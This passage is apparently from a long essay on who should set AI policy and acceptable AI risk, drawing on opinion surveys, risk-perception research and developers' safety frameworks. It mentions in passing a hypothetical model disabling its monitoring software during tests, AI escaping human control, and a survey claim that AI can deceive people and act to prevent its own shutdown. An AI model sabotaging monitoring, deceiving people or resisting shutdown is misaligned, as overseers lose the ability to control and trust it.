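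The wording may also have widened the safety gap. Respondents read that the safety option would protect people from harm, but not who would benefit from the innovation option. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by introducing each topic with descriptions of benefits and risks of similar length. Still, respondents could choose safety without accepting a stated downside, such as slower growth. The size of a gap also depends on how different the two options are, so a choice between government inspectors and no enforcement might have produced a much larger gap on regulatory design.

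The researchers randomized the order of the topics, which gives better evidence of how firm these preferences were. The preference for government was 4 points stronger when a topic came second than when it came first, and 2.9 points stronger when it came third than when it came first. This implies that respondents had almost no preference for government on the first topic they saw. The preference for safety didn't change detectably with the order. Respondents seem to have had a view on safety before the survey and formed one on government while taking it.

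Knowledge made a similar difference. The roughly 3,300 respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred government authority more strongly than the rest did, but preferred safety about as strongly. This is consistent with knowledge mattering more for choosing means than aims. But it's only a correlation, and the questions were easy. One asked people to pick out the AI company from a list that included a shipping firm and an insurer.

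Social position, by contrast, was associated with a difference in goals. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group. People in this group may know more about AI's benefits, or they may expect a larger share of them. The second explanation looks a little more likely, because people who scored well on the factual questions did not care less about safety. If it's right, letting the highly educated choose the goals would tilt policy towards their own interests, as Christiano fears.

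The evidence that people hold firmer views on goals is therefore reasonably good in Germany, Britain and the United States, where the safety gap was several times larger than the others, but it doesn't justify assuming the same everywhere.

### Sorting five poll questions

Real poll questions are harder to sort because they rarely separate goals, facts and regulatory design. The first question below is from Quinnipiac, and the other four are from the AI Policy Institute.

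| Question and result | Goal | Factual belief | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development (86% support) | Safety before speed | Outsiders can write standards that catch real dangers | Companies don't set their own standards |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (86% agree) | People keep control of AI | Such a switch can be built and would work | None specified |
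| Mandatory safety testing before release (71% support) | Find dangers before they reach the public | Tests can find them, and release is when the danger starts | Compulsory tests, with no stated pass mark |
| A ban on local data centres (57% or 38%, depending on the alternative) | Protect residents, or stop unregulated AI | Data centres raise local costs, or a ban would restrain AI | A local ban |
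| Barring states from regulating AI (16% support) | One set of rules for the whole country | Differing state laws hold companies back | States lose their power to make AI rules |

One way to sort an answer is to ask what new information would change it. Suppose engineers proved that nobody could guarantee an off switch for a system with copies on thousands of computers. A respondent might give up on the switch, or she might conclude that companies shouldn't build such a system. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Many of these voters, then, probably support the switch because they want to keep control, which is a goal. An official can cite the 86% in support of that goal. She can't use it to choose between controlling access to chips, withdrawing access to a model and cutting the power to a data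 centre, because the question did not specify a mechanism.

Quinnipiac's question is the most useful of the five as evidence about goals because it states what people would have to give up, and so asks for the kind of trade-off that Christiano wants citizens to decide. The result on testing deserves less weight as a judgement of method. A system could cause harm inside the company before its release, and a test might miss the danger. The result doesn't show whether respondents would still support testing after a briefing on these problems.

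The data-centre question is mostly about regulatory design. Support for the ban depended heavily on whether the alternative included AI rules, so many people were using the ban as a substitute for regulation. Others objected to local costs such as electricity bills, and they can judge better than an expert how much those costs matter to them.

Barring states from regulating AI is also a design choice, but it raises the question of who should hold power. Half of the voters polled would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. These results are enough to reject the claim that the public demands a federal override, but they don't settle how power should be divided, a question on which a third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure.

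### Objections to the division

The choice of means also involves values. A government might reduce AI risk by monitoring everyone who rents large numbers of chips, or by licensing only two companies to build frontier systems. Even if both policies worked, a citizen could reasonably object to the surveillance or the concentration of power. Christiano can accommodate such objections because he counts rights and limits on what the state may do as aims. Citizens can therefore reject a policy on principle without judging how well it would work.

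That reply gives citizens a much larger role than it first appears to, since most regulatory designs affect somebody's rights or power. It also depends on people being able to state their limits in advance, but they may discover an objection only after they see a specific proposal, just as the wearer in Dewey's example has to put on the shoe to learn that it pinches. Officials who take the reply seriously would need to consult the public again on a draft before they settle the design.

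Goals can also be too vague to bind anyone. Officials can say that almost any AI policy promotes safety, including one that leaves companies alone so that they can invest in safety research. Christiano argues that citizens must choose trade-offs precise enough to guide policy, but few polls ask for that much detail. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted some delay, but nobody knows whether they meant a month or ten years. A vague goal still rules out some policies. An official who has accepted "safety before speed" can't defend dropping a safety test just because it would delay a release. She could make the goal more binding by announcing in advance what result would count as failure.

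The most troubling objection is that whoever separates goals from means gains power over both. A worried voter sees whether to build AI that surpasses human abilities as a question about goals, but a developer may call it a technical matter of research planning. If officials accept the developer's label, voters lose their say. Campaigners can do the reverse and present a technical dispute, such as whether a particular test works, as a moral one. Researchers also limit which choices the public can express. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose between forms of regulation, but not a halt to development or an absence of rules.

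Christiano's best protection against this is open argument, in which rival parties and groups challenge each other's labels. He accepts that people who rely on quick cues are easy to manipulate and hopes that adversarial debate will reduce the opportunities, though he says this needs much more work. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, the book that contains his 2012 essay, Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors warn that wealthy interests can shift the balance of reasons in many places at once by funding campaigns, media, interest groups and even university research. Open debate about AI policy could still be lopsided, because companies and donors pay for much of the argument.

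A legislator can protect herself to some extent by asking anyone who calls a question technical to state the value judgement it contains. An adviser might say, for example, that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is low enough to go ahead. Other experts can check the estimate, but whether it is low enough is a decision about what other people should have to risk, and expertise in machine learning doesn't entitle anyone to make that decision for them.

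## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable

Suppose every AI researcher agreed that releasing a certain system this year carried a 1% chance of catastrophe. A government would still have to decide whether to allow the release, and it could not determine by measurement how much danger the benefits are worth. Advocates of stricter rules can base their strongest argument on this. Acceptable risk (the danger people are willing to bear for the benefits) depends on what people value, so the people who would bear the danger should judge it. Christiano's division of labour assigns trade-offs like this one to citizens.

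### Voluntary risks, imposed risks and dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to infer how much risk society accepts. He compared the deaths per hour from activities such as skiing, flying and generating electricity with estimates of their benefits. He assumed that decades of trial and error had brought each activity's risk to a level the public found acceptable. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accepted roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from activities others imposed on them.

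Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice takes a voluntary risk. A company she has never dealt with imposes a risk on her if it trains a system that could escape its control, and she can't avoid that risk by cancelling her chatbot subscription. On Starr's figures, she could reasonably accept the voluntary risk and refuse a much smaller imposed one.

Starr's method counts a risk as accepted if people endured it, even though workers have often endured deadly machinery because they needed the wages. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly which risks they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), participants in Oregon rated 30 activities and technologies and judged many of the existing risks too high. They would tolerate more risk from activities with greater benefits.

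The same group then questioned whether a society could have one acceptable level of risk. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that became the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that people accept options, each of which combines a risk with benefits and costs. A 1% chance of dying in an operation may be acceptable if the alternative is an untreated tumour, but not if the patient could safely wait a year for a better operation. They examined three ways to choose: trusting professionals, comparing the new risk with risks society already tolerates, and formally analysing costs and benefits. All three involve value judgements, and each can hide them.

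AI researchers often compare AI's risks with those that other industries accept. According to the University of Queensland (2026), experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for each of 5 categories of AI risk, out of 24, even if the world adopted pragmatic safeguards. Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. He is probably right about those industries, but someone who expects AI to cure most cancers could accept more risk from it than from a faster aeroplane without being inconsistent.

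Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) explained why the public and experts rank dangers so differently. People's ratings of 81 hazards varied mainly by dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed, and unfamiliarity was high for those that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed the expected number of deaths. In one comparison of 30 hazards, college students ranked nuclear power riskiest and experts ranked it 20th. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts did.

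An AI system that escapes human control would rate high for both dread and unfamiliarity. People would therefore want strict rules for it across a wide range of probabilities, so their demand for rules is poor evidence of how likely an escape is. But their dread would be partly based on facts, since they would have no control over such a system and didn't agree to its construction.

### Deciding that the evidence is good enough

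Experts also make value judgements when they measure a danger. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

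Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 2% has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these decisions arise early in research. She described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and who counted different numbers of tumours. Classing borderline slides as cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, but classing them as harmless makes it more likely that people will be poisoned. An AI tester faces the same choice if a model switches off its monitoring software in 3 of 1,000 runs and she must record this as sabotage or a bug.

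Voters can say that they would rather have ten false alarms than one missed danger without classifying the three runs themselves. Testers can apply that preference or publish the results under both classifications.

### A worked example

The trade-off becomes clearer with numbers. Let D be the value of what society gains by going ahead with a system now rather than waiting. Let L be the value of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe that going ahead adds. The expected result is:

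net gain = D − p × L

Going ahead is worthwhile only if p, the probability of catastrophe, is below D/L, where D is how good the gain would be and L is how bad the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the gain is good, the limit is 1%. If it would be 10 times as bad, the limit is 10%. Experts can help estimate p, but the ratio of D to L is mainly a value judgement.

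| Person | Estimate of p | L compared with D | Highest acceptable p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient hoping for a new treatment | 3% | 10 times | 10% | Go ahead |
| Parent of young children | 3% | 100 times | 1% | Wait |
| Historian thinking of future generations | 0.5% | 1,000 times | 0.1% | Wait |

The patient and the parent agree about the danger but choose different policies. The historian disagrees with them about the danger but chooses the same policy as the parent. If an expert persuades the parent that p is 2% instead of 3%, her decision stays the same, because both figures are above her limit.

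Americans also differ in what they conclude from the danger they see. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That is 63% in total, but only 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk and did not support a pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, while others may have doubted that a pause would work.

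Those doubts matter because p is the *added* probability. Extinction estimates from AI's best-known figures, such as the 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), describe the total danger. A developer who believes rivals will build the same system anyway may think his company adds almost nothing to that total. A government negotiating a treaty that would stop every developer has to consider a much larger p.

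D is partly a matter of fact, since economists and doctors can estimate how much sooner new treatments would arrive, but values still make a large difference. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and he asked how long a society should keep using it. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, the society should continue for about 40 years and accept a total risk of about one in three. If the dollar is worth only a quarter as much to that person, the society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%, even though the growth and the annual risk are the same.

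Jones counts everybody's gains and losses, as does *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which asks what probability of doom a "benevolent social planner" would tolerate for faster growth. People who own AI companies have different incentives. Suppose an owner and his neighbour would lose equally in a catastrophe, but the owner would gain ten times as much from going ahead. If the project is worthwhile for the neighbour only up to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it is worthwhile for the owner up to 1%. At 0.5%, he would expect to gain from a project that she would expect to lose from. This is the advocates' best reason for not leaving the decision to the industry, and it applies even if owners are honest.

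AI experts without a commercial stake may also weigh risks against benefits differently from the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments in AI. The experts expected lower risks and greater benefits. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. If these experts decided for everyone, their decisions would reflect that weighting as well as their knowledge. However, participants rated scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs", so the study can't show what chance of catastrophe either group would accept.

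### Sunstein's objection and the reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that public fear reflects a considered judgement about trade-offs. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that strong emotion makes people focus on the worst outcome and neglect how likely it is. He relies partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in which people used probability sensibly when money was at stake but nearly ignored it when they imagined a painful electric shock. They offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the typical offer was $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at 99%.

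Someone who responds to AI in this way has a strong view of L and mostly ignores p. She might give the same answer even after learning that new safeguards had cut the danger from 5% to 0.05%. Sunstein wants governments to rely on cost-benefit analysis instead, and he warns that precautions have their own dangers, which fearful people overlook. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi similarly wrote in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but vivid risks, and to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies. The risk of AI catastrophe is vivid and hard to estimate, but experts disagree about whether it is unlikely.

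Dan Kahan, Slovic and two co-authors replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that Sunstein mistakes values for errors. They argue that people's perceptions of risk follow their views of a good society. Egalitarians tend to fear industrial hazards because they object to the inequality that industry produces, while individualists tend to dismiss the same hazards because regulation would restrict markets. A woman may oppose a nuclear plant because a company can endanger her town without its consent, keep most of the profit and leave her no control over what happens. An analyst who counts only expected deaths overlooks these objections.

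Sunstein replied the same year, in *Misfearing*, that people with different values still make factual claims and can get them wrong. He has the stronger argument about probabilities, and Kahan's own theory supports it. If egalitarians estimate a higher chance of disaster because they dislike who profits, their estimate is a poor guide to the actual probability. Their objection to unfairness can still be a good reason to refuse the risk, even if the probability turns out to be half as large.

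Slovic had never claimed that the public estimates danger well. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed roughly 15 times as many. They warned that faulty perceptions would misdirect protective efforts, but also thought facts alone could not settle policy.

People don't seem to judge risk and benefit separately, which is a harder problem for both sides. Brauner and colleagues note from earlier research that people tend to see useful technologies as safer and risky ones as less useful. Someone who likes AI may therefore report both a large D and a small p out of the same general feeling. The experts' more favourable ratings also fit this pattern, so it would be unfair to hold it only against the public.

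### Asking the public for a tolerable probability

The best way to learn how much risk people will accept is to ask them, stating both the probability and the benefit. Few surveys do this. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes the closest, an Australian survey of 933 people in 2025. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, helped run the survey and favours mandatory safety testing.

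Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For these people, a catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as those benefits are good. In another question, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Because the delay removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, a consistent supporter must think a catastrophe would be at least 22 times as bad as losing ten years of advanced AI (1 ÷ 0.045). A majority supported even delays of 50 years.

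By contrast, the survey's headline result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, is much less useful because respondents did not have to give up anything for that safety. Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier also seems to treat a possible catastrophe as a steady number of deaths, since he compares the risk to five airliners crashing every day. Many people would consider a small chance of everyone dying together worse than the same expected number of deaths spread over a century. In other questions, Noetel asked about catastrophe directly, which avoids this problem.

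They also avoid a problem with most polls on slowing AI, because they supply p, the chance of catastrophe. One supporter of a pause may think that the chance is 50% and accept 10%, while another may think that it is 2% and accept 1%. Both give the same answer, so an official can't tell from the poll how much risk either would accept. If both later learned that the chance was 5%, only the first should stop supporting a pause.

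People's guesses at p can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 raised its median estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. People chose to attend, so these levels are weak evidence of what the wider public believes. Still, a policy based on this audience's guess could have changed in one evening.

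Supplying p does not remove every difficulty, because people handle very small probabilities inconsistently. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) drew on experiments in which people preferred to insure against likely small losses rather than rare ruinous ones. This is almost the reverse of what Sunstein describes. People seem to either ignore a small probability or exaggerate it, depending on whether something makes them think about the outcome.

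The period over which a survey states the risk may matter just as much. In a 1978 study of seat belts, the same three researchers told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and others that it was about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving. These figures describe the same danger, but 39% of those given the lifetime figure expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% of those given the single-trip figure. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 1 in 7,400 a year, and pollsters who used the annual figure would probably find a more tolerant public.

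People may not consider the size of the loss either. Some voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top issues, which they probably wouldn't have done if they routinely multiplied an enormous loss by its probability. Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk may have been reacting to the word "catastrophe" without weighing the catastrophe against 20 more years of life.

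As Noetel describes the question, respondents were told how much safer a ten-year delay in AI would make them but not what they would go without. Zeckhauser and Viscusi warned that people are likely to demand extravagant protection when they bear a risk but not the cost of reducing it. Most Australians would lose something if AI were delayed, such as earlier access to medical treatments, but they would never be told how much they had lost. Researchers could improve the question by telling half of the respondents how many years a dementia treatment might be delayed and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

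Hidden trade-offs cannot fully explain the public's caution, though. The question about climate change and longer lives named two large benefits, and half of the respondents still refused the risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted to slow its development without stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, large numbers chose safety even though it competed with staying ahead of other countries.

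Some people reject the whole calculation. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. The rest either agreed or took no side. Someone who believes that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits has no ratio of D to L, so averaging her with everyone else would misrepresent her view.

National surveys also leave out most of the people at risk, which matters if everyone at risk should have a say. Americans are only about 4% of people alive today, and children and future generations can't answer a poll. A vote can't provide individual consent either, since a majority that accepts a 1% risk imposes it on the minority. The advocates' argument is therefore a stronger case against letting a company decide alone than for letting an American majority decide for the world.

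### What developers say they will tolerate

Developers already decide how much AI risk is acceptable whenever they release a system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) examined how twelve developers explained this decision in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. The paper compared the frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It defined a risk tolerance as the maximum risk that a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm.

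As of December 2025, no AI company had stated how much risk it would accept. OpenAI and xAI described the severity of some harms, but not the probability of those harms that they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but set none for losing control of a system. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to its capability thresholds for misaligned AI because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

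On the criteria for setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. The scores involve some subjective judgement, and they measure what companies wrote down, so a company could have a careful internal limit and still score badly. But outsiders can't compare an unpublished limit with what the public wants.

Companies may have a good reason not to publish a limit on the probability of harm they will accept. Nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of a new model well enough to show that it is below 1%, so a precise limit could create false confidence. But a company that releases a model has decided that the danger is low enough. Without a stated limit, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its choice of safeguards sets one implicitly, and outsiders will struggle to notice if the company later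 accepts more danger.

Almost none of the companies described asking outsiders what risk would be acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released an equally dangerous system without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In terms of the worked example, Anthropic is claiming that its own p is small, which may be true. But if several companies reason this way, each can add a small risk that looks acceptable on its own, while the total rises above what any of them would have chosen.

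Fischhoff argued in 1994 that a stated level of acceptable risk would let citizens judge how well government protects them, even if they had not mastered the technical details. A regulator could apply this to AI by requiring each developer to publish the probability of catastrophe it would accept, over what period and for what benefits. Other experts could then check whether the system stays within that limit. If a company stated a limit of 2%, the public could object that this was too high without understanding how the model works, and the company would have to explain which benefits justified it.

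## Checking whether more knowledge would reduce public concern

A company told that its 2% limit is too high could reply that people would accept the figure if they understood AI better. Researchers who study attitudes to science call this reasoning the knowledge-deficit model. It holds that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, so teaching them would remove the distrust. If the model were right about frontier AI, the worried majorities should shrink as people learned more, and an official might reasonably wait for that to happen. Surveys offer a rough test of whether people who know more about AI worry less.

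### The Royal Society's 1985 report

Critics usually trace the model to the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), which a group chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote for Britain's national academy of sciences. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *"The Public Understanding of Science" – a generation on* that British scientists felt their work was under attack in the middle of the Thatcher years, especially research with no immediate use.

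Bodmer's group warned that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. It also complained that people demanded absolute safety from medicines and nuclear power stations but accepted far lower standards in private transport. The group acknowledged that beliefs about personal freedom and large organisations might explain some of this, but blamed much of it on a poor understanding of risk. Starr's distinction between voluntary and imposed risks could also explain it, since drivers choose their risk and people living near a power station do not.

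The group wrote that wider understanding would "not automatically lead to a consensus", and it left society to decide whether an end justified the means. It acknowledged that researchers had made little effort to measure what adults understood, and asked for studies of whether understanding affected their attitudes. Some of its best evidence came from an American survey published in 1982. Of the fifth of respondents who were most interested in science and knew most about it, 90% thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harm, compared with 66% of the least attentive three-fifths. But people who already like science probably read more about it, so the survey couldn't show whether the knowledge or the favourable attitude came first.

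The model that critics later attacked was cruder than this. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes it as a model in which resistance comes from ignorance, superstition and fear, and people would be much less sceptical of nuclear energy or genetic science if they understood the science behind it. In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised it for treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge. The Royal Society revisited Bodmer's report in 2026 and described a shift since then towards two-way dialogue.

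### Evidence against the model

The critics' best-known case is the sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), based on in-depth interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills in May 1986. Government scientists first played down the danger, but in June ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. The ban was meant to last three weeks, because the scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. They had relied on knowledge of clay soils, which lock caesium in. But the hills had acidic, peaty soils, where plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

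The farmers knew a lot about sheep, though little about caesium. When scientists fenced animals into small plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium, farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment because of the problem they had described. Many farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. A lecture on radiation would have done little to restore the farmers' trust, because much of their distrust came from watching experts make mistakes and sound certain.

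Wynne studied one group of farmers in an unusual situation, so his interviews can't show how often distrust is so well founded. Unlike the farmers, voters judging future AI systems have no direct experience to draw on. But they don't need to know how a company's models work to judge whether it has kept its earlier promises.

Allum and colleagues combined 193 nationally representative surveys conducted in 40 countries since 1989. Interviewers had tested people's knowledge with true-or-false statements such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" and asked about their attitudes to science. After adjusting for characteristics such as education and gender, they found a small positive correlation between general knowledge of science and favourable general attitudes towards it. The correlation varied little between cultures but more between fields of science.

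Earlier research had found that the link was weaker for particular technologies and sometimes ran the other way. In one British study that Allum and colleagues review, people who knew more science liked science more in general but were less favourable to research on human embryos. Another study found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it. On this evidence, knowledge may firm up opinions more than it makes them favourable, so it could reduce nonattitudes without reducing concern.

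*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found the general correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries, so critics who say the two are unrelated are wrong. However, a reliable correlation can still explain very little. Even a correlation of 0.2 would leave 96% of the variation in attitudes unexplained (1 − 0.2²). The finding also concerns science as a whole, and the link is least dependable for disputed technologies such as frontier AI.

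Climate change is another disputed subject. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their science knowledge and numerical skill. If ignorance explained why many Americans were unconcerned, high scorers should have worried more. Instead, they worried very slightly less, with concern correlating at −0.05 with science knowledge and −0.09 with numerical skill.

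The average combined two opposite trends. Higher scorers were a little more concerned about climate change among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, but less concerned among people with hierarchical and individualist values. The highest scorers were therefore the most divided. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, and that skilled reasoners are better at finding arguments for what their group believes. High scorers might instead know more about what their own side's experts say. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

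AI has not yet divided Americans in the same way. Majorities of both parties told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate it. Germany showed signs of a political divide as early as June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a government survey of 1,506 people and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Looking for information about AI mainly predicted whether people had heard of the rules. If American parties take opposite sides on AI, a public information campaign could widen the disagreement.

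### Tested and claimed knowledge of AI

A survey for the Future of Life Institute comes closest to applying the deficit model's test to advanced AI. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked them what AI could already do and scored their answers out of 16. It classed 24% of respondents as high scorers (12 or more), 61% as moderate and 15% as low (7 or fewer). Respondents then read short descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled humans, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds them.

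| View | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Never develop expert-level AI, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
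| Develop expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible | 18% | 16% | 21% |

These results are the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. People who scored well were more enthusiastic about some benefits, but they also took the dangers more seriously and wanted more caution.

The design of the quiz accounts for some of this. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents knew the first, and fewer still knew the second. Anyone who believes that AI can do these things has a reason to worry, so if a quiz counts these beliefs as knowledge, people who score well will tend to be worried. A quiz on how much electricity a data centre uses might have produced a different pattern.

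Low scorers may also have paid less attention to the survey. Careless answers pull results towards the middle, and low scorers were less likely to endorse even curing diseases, which hardly anyone opposes. The groups also differed in age. 47% of high scorers were 55 or older, while 36% of low scorers were under 35, and older people were more cautious about AI. The results therefore don't establish that learning about AI made anyone more worried. But knowledge could be reducing concern only if these problems were masking a very large effect.

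Asking people how much they *think* they know gives a different answer. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of people who worked in AI, compared with 39% of those who scored low on the quiz. Of the people who wanted expert-level AI stopped or proven safe first, 58% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. A developer could use these self-ratings to argue that opponents are ignorant, while a campaigner could use quiz results from the same 2,000 people to argue that opponents are well informed.

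The quiz is the better measure of knowledge, because people often misjudge what they know. But some people who claimed expertise do understand AI well, so they shouldn't all be dismissed. Those who build AI may know about safeguards that a general quiz doesn't cover, though they may also stand to gain from fewer rules. AI workers' answers were also not very consistent. Among them, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, their most popular choice, so at least a few must have supported both.

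Scores were more clearly related to which rules people preferred. High scorers' favourite approach was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals. Low scorers also put heavy regulation first, but their second choice was an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Low scorers were also the only group to name AI companies as their first choice to decide how advanced AI should develop. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that knowledge was associated more with views on who should write the rules than with the preference for safety.

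### Liking AI and wanting rules for it

Enthusiasm for AI rises steeply with use, but regular use doesn't seem to remove the wish for rules. In a 2026 poll by Johns Hopkins University, 80% of skilled daily users were positive about AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it a few times. But the users in that poll also wanted rules for AI, and in Bryson Gillette's survey, the three approaches that daily users supported most were all forms of regulation.

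Greater use of AI has not obviously made Americans overall more favourable to it either. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became less favourable. Many of the new users may have been reluctant, so this doesn't prove that use has no effect, but any positive effect was too weak to outweigh whatever else was changing people's minds.

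People who know more about AI can even be less keen to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared people's understanding of AI with their willingness to use it. In a sample of 1,006 Americans, people who scored lower on a 25-question test about AI were keener to have AI instead of a human design a business plan or make up a funny story. Each extra correct answer went with a drop of 0.1 on a seven-point scale of preference for AI, so someone with 20 correct answers would typically score a full point lower than someone with 10. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI, which was apparently a mistake.

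Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot reproduces patterns in text may be awestruck when it tells a joke, while someone who does know is less impressed. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as processing data, they found that people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. If they are right, companies that teach customers how AI works could make it less appealing. But the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns marketers that stressing the magic may lead people to overestimate what AI can do.

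The same researchers also found some support for the deficit model. In another study, 1,000 people rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete or cost them their humanity. Those who knew less about AI were more afraid of it, though slightly keener to use it. On average, people who answered five more of the 17 knowledge questions correctly rated their fear about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

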